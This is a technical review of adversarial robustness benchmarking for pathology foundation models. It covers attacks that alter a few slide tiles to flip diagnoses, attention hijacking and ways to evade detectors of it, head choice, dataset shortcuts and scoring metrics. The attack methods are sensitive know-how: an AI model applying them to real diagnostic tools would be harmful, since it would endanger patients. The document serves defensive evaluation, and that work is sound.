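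A closed product has no result for a noise pattern made on its own encoder, which makes its worst score look better than an open encoder's. It belongs in a separate list, compared only on patterns from other developers' encoders. A product with an unusual design can still score well on these patterns without being robust. Organisers can check for this by adding patterns from encoders with different square sizes, training methods and network types, and seeing whether the product's lead shrinks.

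## Attacks on whole slides

A slide has thousands of tiles, and an attacker can alter any number of them. The aggregator determines how much the altered tiles affect the diagnosis. Slide tests therefore need both ε and a second budget, K, which limits how many tiles the attacker may change.

Liu and colleagues limited the attack to K tiles because attacking every tile takes too much computation and makes the attack easier to notice. The first reason is sound when the noise is computed separately for each tile. The second is weaker, because someone who can replace a slide file can alter every tile, and noise that is invisible on one tile should be invisible on the rest. Limiting K is still useful for testing whether an aggregator dilutes or amplifies a local change.

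### Moving the slide embedding

Take a slide with tiles *x*₁ to *x_N*, an encoder *f* and an aggregator *A*. The clean slide embedding is *z* = *A*(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x_N*)). Liu and colleagues pick a set *I* of K tiles, add noise to those tiles only, and search for the noise that moves the attacked embedding ẑ furthest from *z*:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathrm{MSE}(\hat{z}, z) \quad \text{with } |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for tiles in } I \text{ and } \delta_i = 0 \text{ for the rest}$$

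MSE is the mean squared difference between the two embeddings. The search uses no labels and no head, so one altered slide can test every task. The paper's formula also maximises over the choice of tiles, but Liu and colleagues chose the tiles at random in their experiments.

Liu and colleagues tested three slide-level models: CHIEF (28 million parameters in the encoder and 1.2 million in the aggregator), TITAN (306 million and 159 million) and PRISM (631 million and 558 million). They used six tasks from five public datasets. For each task, they trained small neural networks as heads and attacked about 300 slides, always using a head that had not seen the slide in training. In the main test, they altered one random tile, about 0.1% of the slide, by up to four levels.

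The table gives each model's clean accuracy (%) followed by its lowest average accuracy under any of the four attack methods.

| Task | CHIEF | PRISM | TITAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, oestrogen receptor status | 87.63 → 87.29 | 83.28 → 57.11 | 85.62 → 79.52 |
| Kidney cancer subtype | 96.39 → 92.78 | 89.95 → 44.42 | 94.50 → 79.12 |
| Lung cancer subtype | 93.14 → 91.58 | 93.06 → 54.51 | 96.18 → 80.90 |
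| Tumour in lymph nodes | 84.31 → 51.34 | 95.30 → 45.39 | 98.32 → 41.78 |
| Brain tumour type, 12 classes | 90.58 → 85.79 | 89.90 → 28.25 | 95.89 → 66.61 |
| Brain tumour, IDH mutation | 91.05 → 89.63 | 88.63 → 51.51 | 91.97 → 82.78 |

The paper's abstract gives the damage as up to 20% "in the worst cases", but the largest drop in its results table is 61.65 points. Across all 72 combinations of model, task and attack, the average drop is 18 points and 26 drops exceed 20, so the abstract's figure is closer to the average drop than to the largest. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference, and there seems to be no later version that does.

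Because attacking one tile in a thousand had such large effects, the experiment needs a control in which a tile goes through the attack software without any added noise. The paper does not report one. If the software prepared that tile slightly differently from the others, the tile could become an outlier before the attack began. Such a mismatch would help explain why damage grew so little between 4 and 64 levels, and why accuracy returned when Liu and colleagues re-encoded every tile with slight random noise. But it could not explain why the gentler Carlini–Wagner attack did far less damage to PRISM than FGSM did, so the noise itself must also matter.

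### Tumour slides and normal slides

The lymph node scores probably fell because the attack made the models call most normal slides "tumour", even though it had no access to labels. In that dataset 160 of the 399 slides contain tumour, so a model that called every slide "tumour" would score about 40%. TITAN scored 41.78% with one altered tile. When Liu and colleagues altered eight tiles at once, all three models scored between 36% and 42%.

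A separate experiment supports this reading. Liu and colleagues took lymph node slides that the models had classified correctly, chose 16 random tiles from each and attacked those tiles one at a time. Attacks succeeded more often on normal slides than on tumour slides. The standard assumption behind slide-level training predicts this difference. Under that assumption, which *Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning* sets out, a slide is positive if at least one tile is positive. The attacker therefore needs only one false tumour tile to get a normal slide misclassified, but must hide every real tumour tile to get a tumour slide misclassified.

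However, altering a normal tile in a tumour slide sometimes made the model miss the tumour. This could not happen under the strict rule, because the tumour tiles are still there. The aggregators must therefore be doing something other than detecting a single positive tile.

### How an aggregator passes on one altered tile

The simplest aggregator averages the tile outputs, so altering one of *N* tiles shifts the result by only 1/*N* of the change in that tile's output. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues averaged the predictions for 100 random tiles per slide. Maximum pooling keeps only the highest value, so one tile can decide the result.

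Attention falls between the two, and an attacker can shift it towards either. In the common form described in *GCE-MIL (2026)*, a small network gives each tile embedding *hᵢ* a score *sᵢ*, and the slide embedding is a weighted average:

$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i h_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_j}}$$

Noise on a tile changes both its embedding and the score that determines its weight. The weight depends exponentially on the score, so a moderate rise in one tile's score can shift most of the weight from all the other tiles to that one.

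A made-up example shows the size of the effect. A slide has 1,000 tiles, each with a tumour value of 0 if healthy and 5 if cancerous. All tiles start with the same attention score, and the tool reports a tumour if the attention-weighted average of their values exceeds 1. In a healthy slide, the attacker raises one tile's value to 5 and its attention score by 7. This increases the tile's weight from 0.1% to *e*⁷/(*e*⁷ + 999), or 52%, and the average from 0 to 2.6, so the tool reports a tumour. In a slide with 300 cancerous tiles, the attacker raises only a healthy tile's attention score, again by 7. The average falls from 1.5 to 0.7, so the tool misses the tumour.

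| Pooling | Healthy slide, clean | Healthy slide, one tile altered | Tumour slide, clean | Tumour slide, one healthy tile altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0.005 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Attention | 0 | 2.62 | 1.5 | 0.72 |
| Maximum | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Averaging resists both attacks, and the attacker would have to alter 201 tiles to push the healthy slide over the threshold. Maximum pooling fails only on the healthy slide, while attention fails on both. Attention's failure on the tumour slide matches the puzzling result above, since a healthy tile can hide a tumour by drawing weight away from it. A trained model would normally give the cancerous tiles more attention before the attack, so the attacker would have to raise the score more than in this example.

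Attention may filter out a blurred tile or a fold in the tissue, but an attacker can choose noise that raises a tile's attention score. This limits the protection that pathology papers often attribute to attention. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, for instance, describes it as able to filter out uninformative or noisy tiles.

Yao (2022), in *Combating Extreme Adversarial Vulnerabilities in WSI Classification*, attacked CLAM, an attention-based aggregator that used features from a ResNet50 to tell two types of lung cancer apart. Yao changed only the tiles with the highest attention for the target class, using FGSM on the full chain of encoder, aggregator and head. Changing fewer than 20 of an average 13,255 tiles, by three levels, lowered accuracy significantly. In most successful attacks, one or more altered tiles ended up with extremely high attention, which Yao calls "attention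 hijacking".

Such extreme weights could reveal the attack, so Yao added a second step that moves the altered tiles' attention back towards its original value, which removed much of the distortion. An attacker who knows that a detector checks only for unusual attention could therefore evade it. Yao also found that very strong noise worked less well, because the altered tiles lost attention. An iterative attack could avoid this by stopping at a smaller and more damaging change.

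Liu and colleagues did not report attention weights, so nobody can tell whether hijacking explains their results. They also acknowledge that they did not separate the encoder's weakness from the aggregator's. They link fragility to model size, but CHIEF, TITAN and PRISM also differ in their encoders, aggregators and training. Recording how far each altered tile's embedding moved, and how far the slide embedding moved in response, would help separate the two weaknesses.

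### More tiles or stronger noise

Liu and colleagues also varied K, using the momentum attack. The table shows accuracy (%) on kidney cancer subtyping when they optimised the noise on all K tiles together.

| Model | No attack | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIEF | 96.39 | 94.16 | 84.88 | 78.01 | 71.48 |
| PRISM | 89.95 | 56.70 | 45.36 | 34.02 | 33.68 |
| TITAN | 94.50 | 79.73 | 65.29 | 43.99 | 26.80 |

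TITAN lost a further 53 points as K rose from one to eight, but only about five as ε rose from 4 to 64 levels in the single-tile test. CHIEF looked almost immune with one altered tile, but fell 25 points below its clean accuracy at K = 8. A benchmark that tested only one tile would badly overstate CHIEF's robustness.

The pixel budget in this experiment is uncertain. It should be four levels by default, which would make the K = 1 column a repeat of the four-level test, but PRISM scored 66.41% in that test and 56.70% in the K = 1 column. In five of the six combinations of model and task, the K = 1 result is closer to the result labelled 16 levels than to the four-level result. The trend with K should still hold as long as every column used the same budget.

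Liu and colleagues also tried altering the tiles one after another, each change building on the earlier ones, which needs less memory than optimising them jointly. Neither approach was consistently better. At K = 8 on the kidney task, joint optimisation did more damage to CHIEF and TITAN, and the sequential version did more to PRISM. An attacker could run both and keep the more damaging result for each slide.

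The number of attacked tiles can be given as a count or as a share of the slide, and the better choice depends on the aggregator. With averaging, damage depends on the share, so attacking eight tiles matters far more in a biopsy of 200 tiles than in a slide of 7,000. With maximum pooling, attacking one tile is enough to cause damage in either. A share is fairer for comparing slides of different sizes, but organisers should also test attacks on a single tile, because this is the clearest way to check whether one tile can dominate the result.

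### Which tiles the attacker chooses

Random selection measures the effect of attacking a typical tile, but a capable attacker would look for a vulnerable one. Even with random selection, averaging over repeats understates the risk. If each random tile had an independent 40% chance of flipping a slide's prediction, average accuracy on slides the model originally got right would be 60%, but an attacker with four tries would succeed on 87% of them. In practice, repeats on the same slide are not independent, so organisers have to count the slides that the model still gets right in every repeat.

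An attacker can use the attention weights to choose which images to compute the gradient from. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Vulnerabilities of Multi-Instance Learning to Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked models that classify sets of images, for example by whether at least one photograph shows a truck. They add the same noise to every image in a set and can compute that noise using only the gradient for the image with the highest attention weight. In a test on handwritten digits, nearly all the attention weights were close to zero, which suggests that most images contribute little to the gradient.

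High attention can fall on background rather than diagnostic tissue. *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology (2026)* describes a lymph node slide with scanner marks where mostly-background tiles made up 19.5% of the input but received 94.9% of CLAM's attention. An attacker could alter such tiles without touching any tissue that a pathologist would examine. In the same study, a model limited to 4,000 tiles per slide reached an AUROC of 0.839 when the researchers excluded mostly-background tiles, and 0.758 when they sampled from all tiles. Tile selection can therefore affect both clean performance and the attacker's options.

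*BagShift (2026)* varies this rule, changing which tiles a trained model receives while holding the encoder and the diagnostic question fixed. A slide benchmark has to hold the tiles fixed while the noise changes, because otherwise an altered tile may never reach the model. A tool that reads a random 4,000 of 13,255 tiles will miss a single altered tile 70% of the time, but will read at least one of eight altered tiles 94% of the time. Liu and colleagues kept a contiguous block of 7,000 tiles from any slide with more than 7,000, and applied the same limit to the clean baseline. This makes their comparison fair but leaves part of those slides untested.

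### Noise on every tile

SlideChat answers written questions about a whole slide. It encodes the slide's tiles with CONCH and passes the embeddings, together with the question, to a language model. Wang and colleagues attacked SlideChat with a universal pattern that they built using CONCH and added to the tiles before encoding.

SlideChat's overall accuracy fell from 54.2% to 49.1%. Its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 60.6% on oestrogen receptor status and from 70.4% to 61.2% on progesterone receptor status. Wang and colleagues conclude that the disruptions accumulate when the tiles are combined, rather than being smoothed out.

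The first half of that conclusion is reasonable. One fixed pattern can move many tile embeddings in a similar direction, and averaging keeps that shared movement while cancelling changes that point in different directions. Supporting the second half would require a test that varies the number of altered tiles, but Wang and colleagues report only one setting for SlideChat.

The overall drop of 5.1 points is also modest for an attack on every tile that uses a pattern built on the model's own encoder, and it is hard to interpret without knowing what guessing would score. The same is true of the receptor result. In the breast cancer dataset that Liu and colleagues used, 77% of slides are positive for the oestrogen receptor, so answering "positive" every time would score 77%. If SlideChat's test slides have a similar balance, its clean accuracy of 79.3% is barely better than that, and the attack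 may have changed how often it answers "positive" more than it destroyed any ability to read receptor status. Publishing how often SlideChat gave each answer before and after the attack would settle this.

### Settings for a slide track

Compute limits how many values of K a benchmark can include. Software can calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to each tile embedding, then backpropagate it through the encoder one tile at a time. Memory is therefore a minor obstacle, and the main constraint is the number of passes through the encoder. The table assumes 300 slides of 5,000 tiles each and a 100-step attack.

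| Tiles altered | K per slide | Encoder gradient calculations for 300 slides |
|---|---|---|
| One tile | 1 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 150,000 |
| 1% | 50 | 1.5 million |
| 10% | 500 | 15 million |
| All | 5,000 | 150 million |

Applying a ready-made universal pattern to every tile needs only 1.5 million ordinary encodings. For a practical slide track, organisers could therefore compute slide-specific noise for one tile, 0.1% and 1% of tiles, and use a universal pattern for 100%. They should limit the number of attack steps rather than the running time. Liu and colleagues' attack took 9.3 hours on TITAN and about half an hour on CHIEF, so a time limit would give slower models a weaker test.

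For each K, the track should include both random tiles, drawn once and published as coordinates, and tiles chosen to do the most damage. If the aggregator provides attention weights, the attacker can simply choose the tiles with the highest weights. For other aggregators, the attacker can try a short attack on a few dozen candidates and continue with those that move the slide embedding furthest. Clean and attacked slides must have the same rule for discarding background and the same limit on tiles per slide.

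The aggregator needs the most care, because a slide score depends on both the encoder and the aggregator. *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions (2026)* repeated its analysis with two other aggregators. Most of its main findings held, but two results from its probing tests depended on the architecture. To compare encoders, organisers should train an averaging aggregator and an attention-based one for each encoder, using the same recipe and slides, and publish both scores. They should also run TITAN, PRISM and CHIEF with their own aggregators and list those results separately, as scores for complete slide models.

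## Choosing tasks, datasets and classifier heads

A robustness score describes a combination of encoder, classifier head and task, because the same shift in an embedding can make one head's prediction wrong without affecting another's.

A linear head gives class *i* the score *wᵢ* · *z* + *bᵢ*, where *z* is the tile's embedding. On the clean tile, the correct class *y* beats a wrong class *j* by the margin

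$$m_j = (w_y - w_j)\cdot z + b_y - b_j$$

An attack that moves the embedding by Δ causes an error if, for any wrong class *j*,

$$(w_y - w_j)\cdot \Delta < -m_j$$

The damage thus depends on the margin and on how far the embedding moves along *w_y* − *w_j*. A head with *C* classes has at most *C* − 1 independent directions like this. On UNI2-h, whose embeddings have 1,536 dimensions, a two-class tumour detector responds to only one direction and a nine-class tissue head responds to at most eight.

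### Four types of head

| Head | How it predicts | What a full-access attacker needs besides the original encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | Takes a majority vote among the most similar training tiles | The embeddings and labels of the training tiles |
| Linear | Computes one weighted sum per class | The head's weights |
| Multilayer | Passes the embedding through a small neural network | The network's weights |
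| Fine-tuned | Uses a head on an encoder that the developer has retrained for the task | The head and the retrained encoder |

A nearest-neighbour head can look robust only because standard gradient-based attacks fail on it. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves every vote unchanged, so the gradient of the vote count is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. The attacker should instead move the embedding towards the closest training tiles of a wrong class, because the distance to those tiles has a useful gradient.

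Linear heads leave the fewest choices to the benchmark's organisers. A multilayer head adds decisions about its size and training, and fine-tuning changes the encoder the benchmark is meant to measure. But even linear heads can differ between encoders if they are tuned separately. Marza and colleagues, for example, choose each head's learning rate and weight penalty by its validation score, so two encoders can have heads with different penalties.

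### Evidence that the head changes the ranking

The choice of head can change how encoders rank on calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Marza and colleagues trained a linear head and a multilayer head with 256 hidden units on each of their 23 encoders. With the multilayer head, the pathology encoder Hibou-L rose from 18th to third in calibration, and another, KEEP, rose from 12th to second. Hibou-L's calibration error barely changed (5.5 and 5.6), but most of the other encoders' errors increased. Their adversarial attack used only linear heads, so the adversarial robustness ranking might also change with another head.

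Direct evidence about attacks comes from everyday photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) tested seven self-supervised networks and one supervised network. They ranked the networks by how much accuracy each lost under attack, first on ImageNet and then on other photograph datasets. With frozen encoders and linear heads, the order largely held. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.79 for image-specific attacks and 0.83 for universal noise. After fine-tuning, it fell to 0.12 for image-specific attacks but was 0.88 for universal noise.

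The change is clear on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives accuracy (%) before and after a one-step FGSM attack for four of the eight networks.

| Network | Linear head | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 91.4 → 42.8 | 96.2 → 62.3 |
| SimCLR | 91.0 → 37.9 | 97.2 → 67.3 |
| DINO | 93.9 → 27.6 | 96.9 → 77.8 |
| SwAV | 93.9 → 19.4 | 96.8 → 79.9 |

With a linear head, SwAV was the least robust of the eight networks and the supervised network was the most robust. After fine-tuning, the two swapped places. The effect was weaker on CIFAR-100, where SwAV rose from last to fourth and the supervised network slipped from first to third. The comparison used FGSM, which is a weak attack, and a stronger one might produce a different order after fine-tuning. The comparison still needs to be repeated on pathology encoders with an iterative attack.

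Çağatan and colleagues also measured how far the attack rotated each embedding and the head's class scores. Networks whose linear heads amplified the rotation most tended to lose the most accuracy. This amplification, the ratio of score rotation to embedding rotation, explained 56–85% of the variation in accuracy loss between networks, but only 5–52% after fine-tuning. These figures come from eight networks and one weak attack, but the ratio takes little extra computing, and a benchmark could report it to help distinguish a fragile encoder from a sensitive head.

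A benchmark can reasonably use a linear head for the main score and repeat the test with a nearest-neighbour head and a 256-unit multilayer head. If the attacker has only the encoder, one set of attacked tiles is enough for all three, because the attack doesn't depend on the head. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes this kind of attacker, whose noise has to work on any classifier built on a public encoder, even after fine-tuning. An attacker with full access can see the head, so organisers have to compute a new attack for each one. If the encoders rank differently under different heads, organisers should publish all three rankings, since an average would hide the disagreement. Fine-tuned models need separate results, with noise built on the original encoder and noise built on the retrained one.

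### What an error means in each task

| Task | What counts as an error | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue classification | The wrong tissue type | A wrong estimate of how much of the sample is tumour |
| Tumour detection | A missed tumour or a false alarm | Delayed treatment, or unnecessary tests |
| Grading | A grade that is too high or too low | Too much or too little treatment |
| Biomarker prediction | The wrong molecular status | A patient misses a useful drug or receives a useless one |
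| Segmentation | Wrong outlines, or missed or invented nuclei | Wrong cell counts and measurements |
| Retrieval | Similar-looking cases with a different diagnosis | A misleading comparison for the pathologist |
| Image–text matching | A description that doesn't fit the tissue | A wrong label or a wrong sentence in a report |

Grades have an order, so a benchmark should record the size of errors as well as their number. Calling a low-grade prostate cancer benign is a smaller error on the scale than calling it the highest grade, yet plain accuracy counts the two equally.

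Biomarker errors are the hardest for people to catch, because a pathologist usually can't determine a mutation or receptor status from an H&E stain. An error may go unnoticed unless the laboratory also runs a molecular test.

Segmentation is usually measured by the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by the sum of the two areas. A slightly wrong border around every nucleus can lower the score as much as several missed nuclei, so organisers should also count missed and falsely detected nuclei. Segmentation uses a separate embedding for each small square of the tile. Attacking the single embedding that summarises the tile may have little effect on the embeddings of the squares, so the attacker should target those directly.

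Robustness in classification is a poor guide to robustness in segmentation. Çağatan and colleagues found no strong correlation between a network's robustness on ImageNet and its robustness in segmentation, where every network lost about three quarters of its score. Marza and colleagues include four segmentation datasets in THUNDER but attack only the 12 classification datasets, and Wang and colleagues leave segmentation to future work.

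For retrieval, a benchmark can count how many of the ten most similar images share the query's diagnosis before and after the attack. It should specify whether the attacker alters the query or the stored images, because one altered stored image could appear in the results of many searches.

For image–text matching, CONCH embeds the tile and a short phrase for each class, such as "an image of" followed by the class name, and picks the class whose phrase embedding is closest to the tile's. The phrase embeddings act as the weights of a linear head, so anyone with the public model can reconstruct the head by guessing the wording. This removes the protection that a private head would provide.

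Wang and colleagues' universal noise cut CONCH's accuracy from 95.6% to 78.9% with a linear head, and from 79.1% to 69.8% with image–text matching. Matching lost fewer points (9.3 against 16.7), but it had fewer correct answers to lose and still ended up less accurate. The error rate rose almost fivefold with the linear head and by less than half with matching. Matching therefore looks more robust if the benchmark reports the drop in accuracy, but less robust if it reports the accuracy that remains. The wording of the phrases used for matching also affects the result, so organisers should fix several versions in advance.

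### Counting missed cancers and false alarms

When tumours are rare in the test set, accuracy can stay high even if a model makes the most dangerous error, missing cancers. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) turn the nine-class colorectal dataset CRC-100K into a tumour-versus-rest test, with about one tumour tile for every eight others. An attack that made a perfect model label every tile "not tumour" would lower its accuracy by only 11 points, although the model would miss every cancer. Yajnik and colleagues score their models with AUROC, which avoids this problem but doesn't measure how many cancers a tool would miss at the threshold it uses in practice.

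In the made-up example below, two encoders face the same attack on 100 tumour tiles and 900 normal ones.

| Encoder | Cancers missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| B | 10 | 190 | 80% |

Encoder A has higher accuracy even though it misses nine cancers in ten. If a missed cancer is weighted *c* times as heavily as a false alarm, the weighted error total is 90*c* + 10 for A and 10*c* + 190 for B, so B is the better choice whenever *c* is above 2.25.

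The right value of *c* depends on how a hospital uses the tool. A false alarm does little harm if a pathologist checks every positive result, but a missed cancer can do great harm if nobody checks the slides the software labels negative. A benchmark should therefore publish the two counts so that hospitals can apply their own weights. If it also includes a single weighted score, pathologists should set *c* for each task before anyone sees the results. For each encoder, organisers should also run one attack that tries to hide tumours and another that tries to create them, because an attack that counts any error as a success may mostly produce whichever kind is easier to cause.

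### CRC-100K and its shortcuts

Wang and colleagues base their main results on CRC-100K, whose 100,000 training tiles come from only 86 slides. A model can do well on this dataset without learning much about tissue. In *NCT-CRC-HE*, Ignatov and Malivenko (2024) classified 53.8% of the test tiles correctly using only each tile's average red, green and blue values, where guessing would score about 11%. Using a histogram of each tile's colours raised this to 82.2%. A small network with 4 million parameters, first trained on everyday photographs, reached 97.7%, slightly more than UNI2-h with a linear head.

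Some of the colour differences are real, since fat looks paler than muscle, but others come from image processing. Ignatov and Malivenko found much heavier JPEG compression in many tiles of fat and background than in tiles of debris and normal mucosa. Most background tiles were corrupted, and almost half of the debris tiles in the test set had an unnatural blue tint.

Correcting the colours does not solve the problem. In *Quantifying Color and Distortion Biases in the NCT-CRC-HE-100K Histopathology Dataset*, Rodrigues, Serrano and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on colour statistics from 13,500 of the tiles. It scored 82.3% on the original colours and 78.7% after Macenko normalisation, the method the dataset's creators used. None of the six normalisation methods they tried brought the score below 77%, and fat and background stayed easy to separate.

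These shortcuts could distort a robustness test in either direction. With a budget of four levels, an attacker can shift a tile's average colour by at most four levels, so an encoder that relies on average colour may look robust. One that relies on faint compression patterns may look fragile, because noise can easily overwrite them. Neither result would reveal much about how the encoder handles tissue. The blue tint also limits the attacker. Rodrigues and colleagues show a debris tile in which 99.85% of pixels already have the maximum blue value, so an attacker can only lower the blue in those pixels.

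Near-perfect clean scores make it hard to see whether a more robust encoder is also less accurate. UNI2-h, Virchow2 and Prov-GigaPath, for example, all score between 96.4% and 97.4%. Easy tiles also tend to have large margins, so an attack has to move their embeddings further to change the prediction. An encoder that resists attacks on these tiles may still fail on borderline cases, where a pathologist is most likely to want help.

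High scores on this dataset may not carry over to other hospitals either. *STARC-9* (2025), which introduces a newer set of colorectal tiles, reports that models trained on CRC-100K scored below 90% on independent tiles from Stanford.

### Patient overlap and pretraining data

Tiles from one patient share tissue, stain and scanner, so a random split makes a test too easy. *FHIST* (2022) lists published accuracies for CRC-100K of 98.7% on tiles held out from the main set of 100,000 and 94.3% on the separate test set from other patients. The error rate was more than four times as high on the separate set.

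*APSeg* (2025) describes PanNuke, a dataset for outlining and classifying nuclei, as 256-pixel tiles from 19 tissue types in the Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), divided into three folds. Yajnik and colleagues report that patients and slides overlap between the training and test data in its official splits. They grouped similar tiles by their embeddings and tested each model on a group it had not trained on. Average AUROC fell by 0.23 on PanNuke but by only 0.02 on CRC-100K, and they attribute the larger fall to the overlap. That explanation is incomplete, because holding out a group of similar PanNuke tiles could also remove most of an organ from the training data. Splitting by patient while keeping every organ in both the training and test sets would isolate the effect of overlap.

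Overlap between training and test data probably inflates robust accuracy as well. A test tile that closely resembles a training tile is likely to have a larger margin, and after the attack a nearest-neighbour head may still match it to the adjacent tile on the same slide. Encoders that most strongly capture a patient's or laboratory's characteristics would gain the most, which could change the ranking.

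According to *PanNuke Dataset Extension, Insights and Baselines* (2020), a neural network trained on older datasets helped produce PanNuke's labels, which pathologists then checked. Those datasets include MoNuSeg and CPM17, so *NucFuseRank* (2026) warns that training a model on PanNuke may also expose it to images from them.

An encoder's pretraining data can also include the test slides, without their labels. Phikon and Midnight were pretrained only on TCGA, while Phikon-v2 and MUSK used it along with other sources. Three of THUNDER's 12 classification datasets also come from TCGA. Pretraining usually teaches an encoder to give similar embeddings to altered copies of the same tile, which might make its embeddings of slides from the pretraining data unusually stable. Phikon and Midnight came third and fourth in THUNDER's attack test, but the top two, Virchow2 and UNI2-h, were pretrained on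 private slides. Organisers can test for such an effect by checking whether encoders pretrained on TCGA have a larger advantage on TCGA tiles than on other tiles.

TCGA labels can also reveal where a slide came from. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each TCGA site code belongs to one institution and one cancer type. A model that recognises the source of a slide could therefore predict the cancer type without analysing the tissue.

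### A small task set

A few sound datasets are more useful than many flawed ones and leave more computing time for strong attacks. A benchmark with many datasets can still lack variety. For example, eight of THUNDER's 12 classification datasets cover breast or colorectal cancer. The thresholds below are proposals.

- No patient appears in both the training and test data. Where possible, the test data also come from different hospitals.
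- The best clean score is below 95%, and clean scores differ by several points between encoders.
- A classifier that sees only colours achieves less than half of the best encoder's gain over guessing. On CRC-100K it achieves about 82% of that gain.
- The whole set covers at least four organs and three magnifications.
- Developers declare which public slides they used in pretraining, and organisers mark the affected results.
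- Each cancer task has enough patients with and without the disease to estimate missed cancers and false alarms separately.

No existing dataset has to meet every criterion immediately, since organisers can repair some of the faults:

| Task | Candidate dataset | Main advantage | What organisers should do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour detection | PatchCamelyon: lymph nodes, 10× magnification | Balanced classes and separate patients | Fix one method for enlarging its 96-pixel images |
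| Grading | PANDA: prostate, several hospitals | Ordered grades | Split by patient and keep the grades separate |
| Lesion type | BRACS: breast, seven classes, 40× | Clean scores leave plenty of room | Fix how to cut or shrink its large images |
| Tissue classification | STARC-9: colorectal | An alternative to CRC-100K | Run the colour-only test |
| Biomarker | TCGA CRC-MSI: colorectal, 20× | An error that pathologists can't easily see | Mark encoders pretrained on TCGA |
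| Segmentation | PanNuke: 19 tissue types, 40× | Many organs | Make new splits by patient |

BRACS leaves room for improvement. With nearest-neighbour heads, THUNDER's encoders score between 42.5 and 59.4 on it in F1, a measure out of 100 that balances missed cases against false positives. CRC-100K can remain as an optional test for comparison with Wang and colleagues' results, preferably with a second score that excludes the background class and the corrupted debris tiles.

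## Scoring and ranking the models

A benchmark has to summarize each encoder's results on thousands of attacked tiles in a few numbers, and the choice of numbers can reverse the order of two models. THUNDER, the broadest published comparison of pathology encoders under attack, ranks 23 encoders by how much their performance drops. Phikon ranks above Midnight because its performance drops less, although Midnight still performs better after the attack.

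### Six scores and what they hide

Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 tiles correctly, and an attack then makes it misclassify 40 of those 80. Four common scores describe this result:

| Score | How to calculate it | Result | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | Tiles still right under attack, out of all tiles | 40% | How many errors the model made without an attack |
| Accuracy drop | Clean accuracy minus robust accuracy | 40 points | How much accuracy is left |
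| Relative drop | Accuracy drop divided by clean accuracy | 50% | Whether the model was any good to begin with |
| Attack success rate | Tiles the attack turned from right to wrong, out of those right at first | 50% | The same |

The relative drop and the attack success rate agree only if the benchmark counts a tile as robust when the model classifies both the clean and attacked versions correctly. An attack that scrambles the embedding can also accidentally correct some wrong answers. If that happened to five of the 20 tiles the model first got wrong, plain accuracy on the attacked tiles would be 45% and the relative drop 44%, while the attack success rate would still be 50%. Some papers also divide by all tiles when calculating the success rate, which counts errors the model was already making as successful attacks.

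These scores all describe a single budget. The fifth score is the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Let *r*(*x*) be that size for tile *x*, with *r* = 0 if the model already gets the clean tile wrong. Robust accuracy at budget ε is then the share of the *n* test tiles for which *r* is larger than ε:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i) > \varepsilon\big]$$

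Researchers often summarise *r* by its median, which can hide a minority of fragile tiles. If 40% of tiles fail at one level and the rest fail at 12 levels, the median is 12. Using a weak attack will also overestimate *r*.

The sixth score is the area under the curve of accuracy against budget, divided by the largest budget tested:

$$A = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{max}} R(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\min\big(r(x_i),\,\varepsilon_{max}\big)}{\varepsilon_{max}}$$

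The second form shows that the area is the average smallest perturbation, capped at the largest budget. Yajnik and colleagues use an area of this kind, with AUROC in place of accuracy. It rewards robustness at every budget, but the result depends on where the curve ends. In this made-up example, two encoders have the same clean accuracy (all figures are percentages):

| Encoder | Clean | 1 level | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Area up to 4 levels | Area up to 16 levels |
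|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 56 | 15 |
| B | 90 | 40 | 38 | 35 | 30 | 20 | 44 | 32 |

Encoder A ranks higher than B when the area under the curve is measured up to four levels, but lower when it is measured up to 16. Half of the longer range lies between 8 and 16 levels, where the noise is easiest to see. Organisers who want a single number should therefore measure the area only up to the four-level cut-off for the main comparison.

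Robust accuracy at a stated attack budget, reported beside clean accuracy, is the best main score because it shows how accurate the model would still be for a user under attack. If organisers also publish whether the model classified each tile correctly when clean and at each budget, anyone can calculate the other scores to within the spacing of the budgets.

### THUNDER's attack and ranking

Marza and colleagues trained a linear head for each of the 23 encoders on each of 12 classification datasets. They then attacked up to 10,000 randomly chosen test tiles per dataset with five-step PGD, using the head and the correct labels. They used budgets of 0.00025, 0.0015 and 0.035, which are probably about 0.01, 0.1 and 2 levels for most encoders. They do not report the step size. The score is the drop in F1, averaged over the datasets, and the main ranking uses the middle budget.

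The whole test takes about seven hours and 20 minutes per encoder on one older data-centre graphics card. A 100-step attack would take roughly 20 times as long, or about six days, which is still practical for a benchmark that tests each encoder once.

The table shows ten of the encoders. The last two columns combine the paper's clean scores with its drops and do not appear in the paper itself. CONCHv1.5 is the tile encoder of TITAN, and ViT-L/16 is a general-purpose model trained on everyday photographs.

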